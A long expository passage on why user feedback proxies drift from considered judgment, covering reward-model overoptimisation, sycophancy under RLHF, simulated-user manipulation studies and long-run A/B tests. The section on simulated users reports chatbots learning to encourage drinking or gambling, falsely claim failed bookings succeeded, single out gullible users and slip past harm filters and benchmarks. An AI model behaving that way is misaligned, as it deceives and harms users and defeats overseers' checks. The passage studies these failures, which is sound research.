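In a live product, outputs, reactions, audiences and standards can all change at once, and nobody can look up what users would have said on reflection. Simulations avoid both problems because researchers write the rule by which a judge responds, decide whether that rule may change, and can apply it to every output. If a proxy gets worse during training while the judge and the questions stay fixed, the cause must be the shift in the model's outputs.

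### Optimising against a judge that never changes

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, designed an experiment that later studies have copied. It used reward models, which are language models altered to score answers. Developers usually train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, called proxies. The gold score stands in for the considered judgment, and the proxy model stands in for the proxy mapping, although here the mapping takes the text of the answer as its input rather than a click.

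The researchers then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the model's own parameters to raise the proxy score. To measure how far either method had moved the policy from its starting point, they used the KL divergence, which is zero when two policies give every answer the same probability and grows as they part. Its unit is the nat. Best-of-n has a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing among 1,000 answers costs about 6 nats. If d is the square root of the divergence and the gold score starts at zero, the gold score follows

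best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000.

Both curves rise and then fall, while the proxy score keeps climbing. For example, with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the reinforcement learning formula gives a gold score that peaks at 1.79 when the policy is about 20 nats from its starting point and returns to zero at about 148 nats.

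Random error in the proxy explains part of this. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise. The answer with the highest proxy score is then likely to rank first partly because of lucky noise, and if the gold scores and the noise vary equally, only half of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in the gold score. If the noise is normally distributed, it only shrinks the gain. The gold score falls only when the relation between the two scores no longer holds on answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length has stopped helping. They attribute the downward term, β, mostly to this kind of failure.

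The paper prints the answers chosen for one riddle, about what is full of holes but still holds water. From 10 candidates, the proxy picked "A sponge". From 100, it picked a sentence about tornadoes, which had a far higher proxy score than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23) and a far lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). From 30,000, it picked a sentence about potholes. The gold model scored this at 0.55, above the 0.48 it gave the correct answer, so the gold model makes mistakes too. The curves describe how a proxy's scores diverge from its judge's. Gao and colleagues say the main thing their experiment leaves out is the further gap between a judge's labels and what people actually want.

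Larger proxies and more comparisons both improved the gold score, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as many distinct comparisons helped, but training on the same ones four times didn't. The researchers also tried penalising divergence from the starting policy. In their set-up, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early and didn't improve the score at a given distance from the starting policy, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

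The problem also occurs when developers train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between divergence and quality but did not remove the decline.

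If more comparisons help, a developer might hope to collect enough of them once and never return. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much that would buy. In their theory, the gain in gold score from M comparisons and a permitted divergence of K nats is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of gold scores and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and leave the policy with no evidence about the rest. Picking the best of N draws from a bell curve gains only about √(2 log N) standard deviations, which is why the logarithm appears.

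They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. When the labels contained no noise, √log M accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score, though plain log M did almost as well for the smallest proxy. The trend held when the researchers added enough noise to flip a third of the labels. Returns diminish severely, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%, and doubling the 300,000 would add less than 3%. The theory also suggests that K, the divergence at which to stop optimising, should grow in proportion to log(pM), so doubling it requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons.

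All of those comparisons came from the starting policy, and the researchers chose the pairs without regard to what the trained policy would later write. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection to future work. The limited benefit of a large one-off collection is therefore a reason to collect some of those labels later in training, on the outputs the policy is producing by then.

### Refreshing the proxy between rounds

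Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough forecast of what refreshing would achieve. Suppose a developer divides a journey of total distance d into k equal legs and trains a new proxy on fresh labels before each one. If α and β stay the same throughout and the distances add up, the final gold score is

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Refreshing the proxy adds βd log k to the gold score, where k is the number of proxies used. It doesn't alter α, so the loss from random error remains. In the invented example, a policy 148 nats from its start has a gold score of 0 with one proxy, 3.4 with two, 5.4 with three and 6.8 with four, so each new proxy adds less than the last. Refreshing helps because the policy moves only a short distance under each proxy and so stays close to the answers that proxy was trained on.

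In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran repeated rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with a simulated judge. The judge was a fixed gold model with 7 billion parameters. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxies had 70 or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions and the gold model labelled them. The researchers then trained a new proxy and trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran most versions of the experiment eight times with different random seeds.

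With only the first proxy, the gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats and went negative. By the fourth round, every way of combining old and new labels kept the score positive at those distances, provided the policy restarted each round from its original state. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. Using only the newest labels was much better than a single round but worse than pooling, and an equal-sized sample drawn from all the rounds did only slightly better than the newest labels alone. For most methods the gains flattened after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth in every setup.

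This result is limited evidence that developers should keep their old labels. Volume probably explains most of the benefit, as Wolf and colleagues suggest. By the fourth round the pooled set was four times the size of the newest one, and when the researchers held the size constant, most of the advantage disappeared. Old labels were also safe to keep in this experiment because the judge never changed. With real users, some verdicts from round one might have been obsolete by round four.

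Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models themselves, by averaging their scores, averaging their parameters or taking the lowest of their scores. With the small proxies, none of these methods clearly beat using the latest proxy alone. With the larger ones, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score came close to pooling the labels by the fourth round.

Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the run over-optimised early and did not recover, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Moving the starting point only part of the way towards the previous round's policy gave steady improvement but could not rescue the worst runs.

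This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' forecast, which assumes that each stage of training continues from the previous one, but the two schedules differ. The forecast divides one training run into short stages, while Wolf and colleagues trained for the full 6,000 steps in every round, so the policy could go well past the peak before new labels arrived. A fresh proxy can stop rewarding bad habits, but the policy still has to unlearn them. Companies that continuously update a live model face more risk because they normally build on the last version, and they have more reason to refresh the proxy before the decline starts than after it. Wolf and colleagues also point out that the loop may not reach performative stability, since a small change in the reward model can produce a large change in the policy.

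### Predicting which behaviours will grow

An over-optimisation curve shows how much quality a policy loses and says little about what the policy does instead. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a formula for the direction in which any particular behaviour moves. Let g measure the behaviour in an answer, let r be the learned reward, and let τ be the strength of optimisation, so that training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(τr). Then for any prompt

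average of g after training − average of g before = Cov(g, e^(τr)) / average of e^(τr)

Both the covariance and the average on the right are taken under the starting policy. A behaviour becomes more common if it is already over-represented among the answers that get high reward. The result is exact for this idealised form of training, and a similar one holds for best-of-n.

If the behaviour is either present or absent, the formula becomes simpler. Let p be the share of answers that show it, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average of e^(τr) over answers with and without it. The share changes by

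p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

The assistant in the earlier worked example gave 80% sound answers and 20% flattering ones, with thumbs-up rates of 50% and 60% respectively. If the reward is the thumbs-up rate, then at τ = 13.9, m₁ is four times m₀, and the share of flattering answers rises by 0.2 × 0.8 × 3 / 1.6 = 0.3, from 20% to 50%. This is the shift that the example assumed.

That shift produces a divergence of only 0.22 nats, between the values for choosing the best of two answers and the best of three. The over-optimisation curves peak at much larger divergences. A limit on total divergence would therefore do little to stop a policy from becoming flattering. Gao and colleagues make the general point that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little divergence. The formula also implies that if the starting policy never flatters, p is zero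 and optimisation has no flattery to amplify.

Shapira and colleagues prove that weak and strong optimisation can push a behaviour in opposite directions. Suppose sound answers always earn a reward of 0.5, while nine in ten flattering answers earn 0.4 and the tenth earns 1.0. Flattery earns less on average, at 0.46. At an optimisation strength of τ = 1, its share of answers falls from 20% to 19.7%. At τ = 10, its share rises to 79%, because the few flattering answers that people love dominate. A developer who saw flattery decline in a short pilot could wrongly conclude that it would also decline in a longer run.

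The reward's bias towards agreement comes from the comparisons used to train it, particularly those in which one answer agrees with a mistaken user and the other corrects them. If raters favour agreement in those pairs, on a log-odds scale, a reward model that fits their choices exactly will favour it too. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but don't test, that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person may share the mistake. If they are right, thumbs-ups would be especially biased, because the person clicking has almost always written the prompt.

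Their experiments measured how often reward models score agreeing with a user's mistake above correcting it. For each of a set of factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When they then applied best-of-n, sycophancy rose with n on those prompts and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. Correction scored higher on most prompts, so these results don't support the idea that preference training always increases sycophancy.

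As a remedy, the paper proposes subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that keeps agreement at its starting level is

λ = max{0, (1/τ) · log(m₁/m₀)}

In the example, the penalty is log 4 / 13.9 = 0.1, which equals the ten-point advantage that flattery had in thumbs-ups. The resulting policy is closer to what unrestricted training would have produced than any other policy that doesn't increase agreement. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with this penalty, though they cite work by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which a similar subtraction reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. Applying the penalty requires a detector that can distinguish agreement from tact, and a way of knowing which users are mistaken. Shapira and colleagues concede that any such detector will be noisy and that a model may learn to exploit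 its errors. The penalty is correct only for the reactions it was calculated from, so a developer would have to recalculate it whenever users' taste for flattery changed.

### Simulated users who can be exploited

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on the ratings of many simulated users in four kinds of conversation. Unlike an experiment with a single fixed judge, this setup can show what happens when users differ and the model can tell them apart.

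| Conversation | What earns a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user describes a temptation such as drinking, gambling or theft | Support for giving in | To encourage the behaviour |
| A user asks for a booking, and the booking tool fails out of sight | No mention of the error | To claim success, stall, or talk the user out of booking |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks and nudge the user towards it |
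| A user asks a politically loaded question | Strong agreement | To agree with extreme views |

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that had already been through safety training. Another copy of it played most of the users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations. In each round, the chatbot held conversations and the simulated users rated them. The researchers then trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations with a method called KTO, which suits thumbs-up data because it needs only good and bad examples, not matched pairs. The next round began with the updated chatbot.

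At first, the model behaved well in almost all conversations, except for some about trying something harmful. Within a few rounds of training, it showed the behaviors in the last column of the table, and they grew more extreme as training continued. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters changed in the same way. No one told the models to deceive. Their answers varied at random, and training reinforced the ones users rated highly.

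In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is implausible for people seeking help with an addiction. So the researchers split the users in the therapy-like conversations into two groups. "Gameable" users gave good ratings for harmful encouragement, and their descriptions mentioned traits such as being easily led. The others rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to give the rest sound advice. This happened even when the model was not told that the gameable users were gullible.

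This is unsurprising given Shapira and colleagues' covariance, which applies to each prompt separately. Harmful encouragement tends to get high ratings from gameable users and low ratings from everyone else. Training will therefore make a model that can distinguish their prompts encourage harm more with gameable users and less with others, even though the average covariance across all users favours better behaviour.

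Ordinary monitoring would easily miss the harm when 2% of users are gameable. If all of them went from never giving a thumbs-up to always giving one, the overall thumbs-up rate would rise by two percentage points. A developer who asked 100 randomly chosen users for a considered judgment would have a 13% chance of reaching no gameable user. On public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the model before training.

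The researchers tried to prevent the harm by mixing general safety examples into each round. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, they had little effect on the harmful behaviour. But they improved the model's benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the problem was shrinking.

Their other approach was to have a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. They tested a plain instruction to look for harm, a longer set of written principles, a five-point scale with a strict cut-off, and a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best, and combining versions didn't reliably combine their benefits. In the therapy-like and political conversations, the filter removed much of the overt harm, but the model learned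 harmful habits from the borderline cases that got through. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage users from taking the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather. Users might never notice this steering, though they would soon have discovered a false booking.

GPT-4o-mini also graded most of the behaviours in the results, though the ratings and the share of users who took harmful actions came directly from the simulation. Both the filters and the grading could therefore miss manipulation too subtle for GPT-4o-mini to detect, so the filters may have worked less well than they appear to.

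Most of the experiments involve output shift, even though these users are open to influence. A simulated user with a gambling problem sends one message, rates one reply and never returns. The rule that produces the rating stays the same throughout training, and only the replies change. Williams and colleagues similarly call what they observed feedback gaming, and reserve the word "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to users, such as changes in their preferences. The conversations about trying something harmful come closest to reaction change, since the model's advice affects what the user does next and the experience affects later ratings. The researchers describe that set-up as unrealistic.

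### When it pays to change the user

A system gains by changing its users' tastes only if the change happens soon enough to count. For example, a hypothetical news recommender shows a reader one story a day. The reader gives a thumbs-up to calm stories 60% of the time and to outrage stories 40% of the time at first. Each outrage story raises the rate for the next one by ten percentage points, up to 90%.

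| Days the recommender plans for | Expected thumbs-ups, calm stories only | Expected thumbs-ups, outrage only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.5 |

A recommender that plans over four days or fewer leaves the reader's taste unchanged. With a horizon of six days or more, its best strategy lowers approval at first in order to create an appetite for outrage. At these longer horizons, optimisation rewards changing the reader's reactions, regardless of what the reader thinks of outrage on reflection.

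A short planning horizon offers only limited protection. If a week of bad news means the reader is shown three outraged stories, the reader will give the fourth a thumbs-up 70% of the time, and even a recommender that plans one day ahead will then keep showing outraged stories. Choosing between versions by live test can select for steering, and it also lengthens the horizon, because a ten-day test favours whatever gets more thumbs-ups within ten days, even if each recommender plans only one day ahead.

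Williams and colleagues cite simulations by Carroll and colleagues (2022) and Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) as empirical evidence that recommender systems can acquire incentives to influence people in problematic ways to get better feedback. They also cite *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, by Krueger and colleagues, among works suggesting that manipulation would be most prominent over long horizons. Williams and colleagues tested this with a chatbot, but the results were inconclusive. When they optimised over up to ten steps of a conversation, training became unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to the training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve.

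Longer horizons may not always be worse. Several of the behaviours in these experiments earn high ratings only because users give the rating before they see the consequences. A user who finds out at the airport that there is no booking will trust the assistant less afterwards, so counting next month's ratings would discourage the system from lying. A longer horizon favours manipulation when influence makes people easier to please, as in the news example, and honesty when people discover the deception and remember it. Which effect is stronger depends on how people change with experience, and in a simulation the researcher has to decide that in advance.

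Williams and colleagues accept that their simulated feedback doesn't represent typical users, but argue that it only has to resemble a small minority, since 2% was enough. That is a fair defence of the claim that a model can learn to single people out, but it doesn't show how many real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to drink, or for how long. Running the same loop on real people would be very expensive and, for such conversations, hard to justify ethically. The closest human evidence they cite is a study by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which training on human ratings led models to mislead the people evaluating factual and programming answers. The stakes there were lower, and the evaluators were not ordinary users rating their own conversations.

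Simulated users also lack a history with the product. Those in Williams and colleagues' experiments never have a second conversation, so none of them tires of flattery or comes to expect it. A researcher could quickly add either response to the simulation, but would need measurements from real people to know which one to add.

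## Randomised experiments on whether people's reactions change

Only experiments on people can show whether users tire of flattery or come to expect it. The usual experiment is an A/B test, in which a company gives one random group of users its current system (A) and another a new system (B), then compares what the two groups do. When a test runs for months, the comparison mixes the effect of seeing B's different outputs with the effect of getting used to them.

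Write y(now, before) for the average reaction of people who use one system now and used the same system or another one before. The result of a long test then splits into two parts:

y(B, B) − y(A, A) = [y(B, A) − y(A, A)] + [y(B, B) − y(B, A)]

The first bracket is the direct effect, or how people with old habits react to new outputs. It comes from output shift. The second bracket is the learned effect, or the difference that a history with B makes among people who all use B now. It comes from reaction change, and also from audience change if B has driven some people away.

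Google's search-advertising team met this problem when studying whether poor ads teach people to ignore ads. The team described its solution in *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) and a companion article, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang). The team found that it couldn't measure the learned effect by subtracting B's effect in the first week from its effect in the twelfth, because the direct effect keeps changing with the seasons and with other updates to the system. The learned effect is often so much smaller that even a slight change in the direct effect hides it. The team also couldn't correct for these changes with a statistical model, because too many factors might interact with B and nobody could predict which ones would.

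### Comparing users who differ only in their past

The team changed the design of the experiment instead:

1. Before the test, both groups use A. If they already behave differently, something is wrong with the set-up.
2. For a few months, one group uses B and the other stays on A.
3. Both groups then use A. Their outputs now come from the same system on the same days, so any difference between them must come from what people learned in step 2.

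Step 3 is the *post-period*. It removes outside drift as well as output shift, because a holiday or news event affects both groups at once. However, the team learns nothing until the months of treatment are over.

A second design measures the learning day by day. Each day, the researchers choose a new random sample of browsers from a large pool that otherwise uses A, and give them B for that day only. These people still have the habits they acquired under A, so comparing them with the group that has used B all along gives the learned effect.

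The post-period measures the learned effect on A's outputs, and daily re-randomisation measures it on B's. The two measurements can differ. In the earlier flattery example, training changed the mix of answers from 80% sound and 20% flattering to 50% each. Users then either tired of flattery, which lowered the thumbs-up rate on flattering answers from 60% to 30%, or came to expect it, which lowered the rate on sound answers from 50% to 30%.

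| What users learn | Result of a long A/B test | Direct effect | Learned effect on the new version | Learned effect on the old version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To tire of flattery | 52% to 40% (−12) | +3 | 40% against 55% (−15) | 46% against 52% (−6) |
| To expect flattery | 52% to 45% (−7) | +3 | 45% against 55% (−10) | 36% against 52% (−16) |

Users who are tired of flattery differ most from other users in their reactions to the new version, which flatters them more. For users who have come to expect flattery, the difference is largest on the old version, which gives them more of the plain answers they now find cold. A developer who knew that training had made flattery more common could therefore tell the two groups apart by running the comparison on both versions, without sorting answers by kind. The thumbs-up rate on the live system would not be enough to do this. But both comparisons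 count only clicks, so the developer would still have to ask people for considered judgments to learn how well a thumbs-up reflects them.

### Learned blindness to ads

Google applied the second design to ten changes in how many search ads it showed and how it ranked them. In each case, people's willingness to click on ads moved gradually towards a new level. Hohnhold and colleagues fitted all ten paths reasonably well with exponential curves that shared one learning rate. Each curve has the form L(1 − e^(−λt)), where L is the eventual change, t is time and λ is the learning rate. Half of the change has happened by t = 0.69/λ.

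The direction of the change depended on the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked, meaning the relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages they led to. Poor ads made people less willing to click on any ad, which the team called *ads blindness*. Good ads had the opposite effect, which they called *sightedness*. The team then built a model that predicts the learned effect from quality measures available within days. They had few cases to build it on because each required a long study, usually with about three months of treatment. The model worked for changes in the number and ranking of ads, but the team found the effects of changes to the page's design much harder to predict.

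Google acted on these results. In 2011 it changed its ad auction to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. On smartphones, where the learned effects were strong, it cut the number of ads by about 50% over two years, although a short test would have supported showing more. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the cut was good for both users and revenue.

This is close to the kind of reaction change that would make the proxy mapping unreliable. Whether people click on an ad partly depends on the quality of earlier ads, so a good ad will get fewer clicks from people who have recently seen bad ones, and a developer who treats clicks as a measure of that ad's quality will underrate it. However, Google measured whole populations and did not follow individuals. If B makes the keenest clickers stop using the search engine, the average willingness to click falls even though nobody who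 remains has changed.

LinkedIn repeated the second design on its news feed. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that varied the minimum gap between ads from three items to nine, with six as the default. About a million members stayed on each setting for roughly three months. About 50 million others saw the changed setting with a probability of 0.42% and otherwise saw the default. Members who stayed on a setting with more ads clicked on a smaller share of them than members who saw that setting only occasionally, and members who stayed on a setting with fewer ads clicked on a larger share. The learned effect was statistically significant but much smaller than the direct effect, and most of the learned effects were still developing when the researchers reported their results.

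In the same data, total interactions with the feed showed no measurable learned effect, but the number of people who interacted did, so a total can miss a change in the audience. Yan and colleagues explain that very active members produce most of the interactions and adapt quickly, while occasional members adapt slowly and make up more of the people counted. A model trained on total clicks would mostly learn from the very active members.

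### Novelty, confusion and a cheaper estimate

Google's post-period delays the answer until the treatment is over, and daily re-randomisation needs an extra group of users and changes to the software that runs experiments. Microsoft, which runs more than a thousand experiments a month, wanted something it could apply to an ordinary A/B test. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, estimate the learned effect by period t as

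(Tₜ − T₁) − (Cₜ − C₁)

T is the average for the group with the new feature, C is the average for the control group, and the subscript gives the period. Subtracting the control group's change removes anything that affected everyone. A *novelty effect* fades as people lose interest in the new feature, and a *primacy effect* grows as they adopt it.

In one test on the msn.com homepage, Microsoft replaced a button that opened Outlook.com with one that opened its Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, clicks on the button beside it by 27%, and clicks on the whole page by 4.7%. The increase on the button then shrank day by day. Sadeghi and colleagues think that people clicked because they expected the old page to open, then tried the neighbouring button to see whether it had changed too. Microsoft stopped the test before it annoyed more people. The extra clicks did not mean approval even on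 the first day, and they went away because users learned what the button did.

A second example needs more caution. About 300,000 users in each group updated an application, and the treatment group saw a special page the first time they opened it afterwards. Over the first three days, that group had 5.07% fewer views of the regular page. By the third week the gap was 1.23% and no longer statistically significant. Sadeghi and colleagues present this as user learning, but the effect would have faded even if nobody had learned anything, because every later visit was the same in both groups.

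The estimate is more precise than one from a staggered design, in which a new group switches to B in each period. With k groups, n users and a correlation of ρ between a user's behaviour in two periods, the estimate's variance is 8(1 − ρ)σ²/n, against 2kσ²/n for the staggered design. With 14 groups and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is seven times smaller. In a simulated two-week test where the true learning rate was 0.33, this method estimated 0.34 with a standard error of 0.05. The staggered design estimated 0.58 with a standard error of 2.1, which is too imprecise to show how fast people learn.

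The formula is precise, but if a feature has a different effect at weekends, it counts the difference as learning. It also assumes that the treatment in period t is the same as in period 1, which is a more serious problem for a model in continuous training. For an assistant that changes every few hours, Tₜ − T₁ includes all the output shift between the two periods. Daily re-randomisation avoids this problem because both groups use the current version, but the developer would have to keep a large pool of users on an old version to draw from, and few companies would like to do that.

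### How long people take to react, and who leaves

Between June 2014 and April 2016, the music service Pandora ran an unusually long test on almost 35 million listeners (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*). It divided them into nine groups that differed in how often ads interrupted the music and how many played each time. Listeners heard an average of 2.7 ads an hour in the lightest group and 5.0 in the heaviest. In the final month, each additional ad per hour reduced listening time by 2.08%, with a margin of error of about 0.23 percentage points.

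This effect took 12 to 15 months to level off. In the first month or two, a 1% increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.02%, but by the end it reduced listening by 0.07%. A test of ordinary length would have understated the response by a factor of three. Pandora later varied the number of ads for more than seven million users over 18 months. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports that listening in this experiment again took more than a year to stabilise, while the number of people buying a subscription stabilised in under six months.

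Goli and colleagues divide the lost listening time into three parts. About 18% came from people listening for less time on the days they used Pandora, 42% from people using it on fewer days, and 40% from listeners who were not active in the final month. That last part is audience change, and it can make the remaining reactions look better. Suppose 90 of 100 listeners give a thumbs-up to 60% of songs, and the other ten, who are harder to please, give one to 20%. The average is 56%. If the ten leave, it rises to 60%, even though the music is no better and nobody's taste has changed. Goli and colleagues raise a similar problem in their own study, since the listeners most sensitive to ads probably left first.

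The experiment had no post-period and no re-randomised group, so it can't fully separate learning from the direct effect. Slow adaptation is still the natural explanation for why the effect tripled, because the difference in ads between the groups stayed roughly constant after the first six weeks. Pandora's ordinary records suggested that more ads reduce paid subscriptions, but the experiment showed that more ads increased them.

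Exposure to recommendations doesn't always create a lasting habit. Spotify personalised podcast recommendations for some users, then returned everyone to the same treatment, so the effects could also be measured after the experiment. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports that the large effects on listening shrank quickly once the experiment ended, and some disappeared. Spotify changed how prominently it displayed podcasts several times in the following months, but it did so for both groups, so these changes don't explain the result. The direct effect was large and the lasting learned effect was small or absent, so a developer who saw podcast streams rise during the test would have been observing output shift.

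None of these experiments asked people what they thought of the service on reflection, but a study of Facebook users came closer. Since 2013, Facebook has shown almost no ads to a random 0.5% of its users from the day they join. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 53,166 people in 13 countries, some from this group and some who saw ads as usual. Each person received one offer of money to give up Facebook for a month and knew that the offer might be real. Their answers were therefore more considered than a click, although they were judgments of the whole service.

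People with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, but the median amount they would accept to give it up was $31.04, compared with $31.95 for people without ads. The price difference was not statistically significant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, several of whom worked for Facebook's owner, conclude that time spent is probably a poor proxy for how ads affect users' welfare. The data are compatible with that conclusion but don't establish it, because the 95% confidence interval includes gaps of up to $3.06, and the gap would have been about $3.00 if value had fallen in proportion to time. The survey also covered only people who still used Facebook.

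### Users who know what a click will do

In all of these cases people reacted to what a system had shown them, but they may also react to what they believe it will do with their response. Someone might give a thumbs-up to a mediocre song to hear more of the band, or scroll past a video they would enjoy because they don't want fifty more like it. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) call this strategization and test for it with a music player they built.

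Researchers recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657. Each person listened to music in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, the researchers told some people that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, told others that it would pay more attention to how long they spent on each song, and told the rest nothing. In fact, the player chose songs at random for everyone. People told that likes and dislikes mattered more used those buttons 11.7 times on average, compared with 6.4 times for people told that listening time mattered more. The average for people told nothing was in between.

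Output shift cannot explain the gap because the songs came from the same random pool. Random assignment rules out audience change, and the five-minute sessions were too short for outside drift. This makes the study the clearest demonstration of reaction change among these experiments, though the cause was a sentence of instructions rather than a history with the system. A company could presumably change what a thumbs-up means overnight by announcing how it uses feedback, without changing the model.

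Cen and colleagues used a second randomisation to address the possibility that participants simply did what they thought the researchers wanted. They promised half of the participants personal recommendations at the end and told the other half that the study was about the general population's taste. The promise raised likes and dislikes by 3.6 per session, quick skips by 3.0 and other clicks on the player by 6.9. The instructions never mentioned most of these actions. People in the listening-time group also used the like button less than people who had been told nothing, although the listening-time group's instructions did not mention likes.

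The researchers were surprised to find no strong evidence that the information about likes mattered most to those who expected recommendations. This fits less well with the explanation that people were trying to improve their recommendations. The researchers suggest that people already believe likes are the best way to influence an algorithm. Another possibility is that the information drew attention to the like button, while the promise of recommendations made people more active in general.

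In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described behaving strategically on real platforms. One had given a thumbs-up to a song they hated because they wanted more punk. The figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers and its totals varied considerably between runs. Even so, such behaviour makes it risky to compare click rates between versions of a system. As Cen and colleagues point out, people may click "like" more often under a new algorithm because they dislike its suggestions and are trying to correct it.

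### A month with a friendly assistant

For AI assistants, the most informative trial is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 2,028 adults representative of the UK population, and 89% of them finished. The researchers used a *steering vector*, a pattern added to or subtracted from the internal activity of the open model Llama-3.1-70B. Adding it made the model warm and personal, with jokes, signs of emotion and claims to have had personal experiences, while subtracting it made the model cool and formal. Each participant used one of five versions throughout, talking with it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks and rating it after every conversation.

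| Measure, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Average lead of the warm versions | Change during the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | 7.4 | Lead fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2, not significant | Lead stayed about the same |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 | Rose 1.9 a week overall, faster with warmer models |
| Feeling understood and connected | 10.3 | Fell 1.7 a week overall, faster with warmer models |
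| Intention to seek AI companionship | 5.8 | Compared only before and after |

The researchers interpret this as a separation of liking from wanting, in which the warm versions lost much of their initial appeal while people became more attached to them. The evidence for the change in liking is fairly strong. The models did not train during the month, and participants stayed in their randomly assigned groups, so neither a shift in the models' outputs nor the season explains why the warm versions' lead shrank by 62%. Slightly more than half of the shrinkage came from higher ratings for the formal versions, which rose by 0.19 points a session, and the rest from lower ratings for the warm ones, which fell by 0.17 points a session. A developer who measured the appeal of warmth only on the first day would overestimate its appeal at the end of the month nearly threefold.

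The evidence on wanting is weaker. Sadness at the end of conversations rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may partly reflect the end of the study. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of 1,506 people who had talked to it only once, but Kirk and colleagues did not assign people to the two studies at random. When they classified participants by individual trend, about 23% came to want the model more but like it less, and 45% came to want it more and like it more. Kirk and colleagues estimate one additional case of wanting more and liking less for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a formal one.

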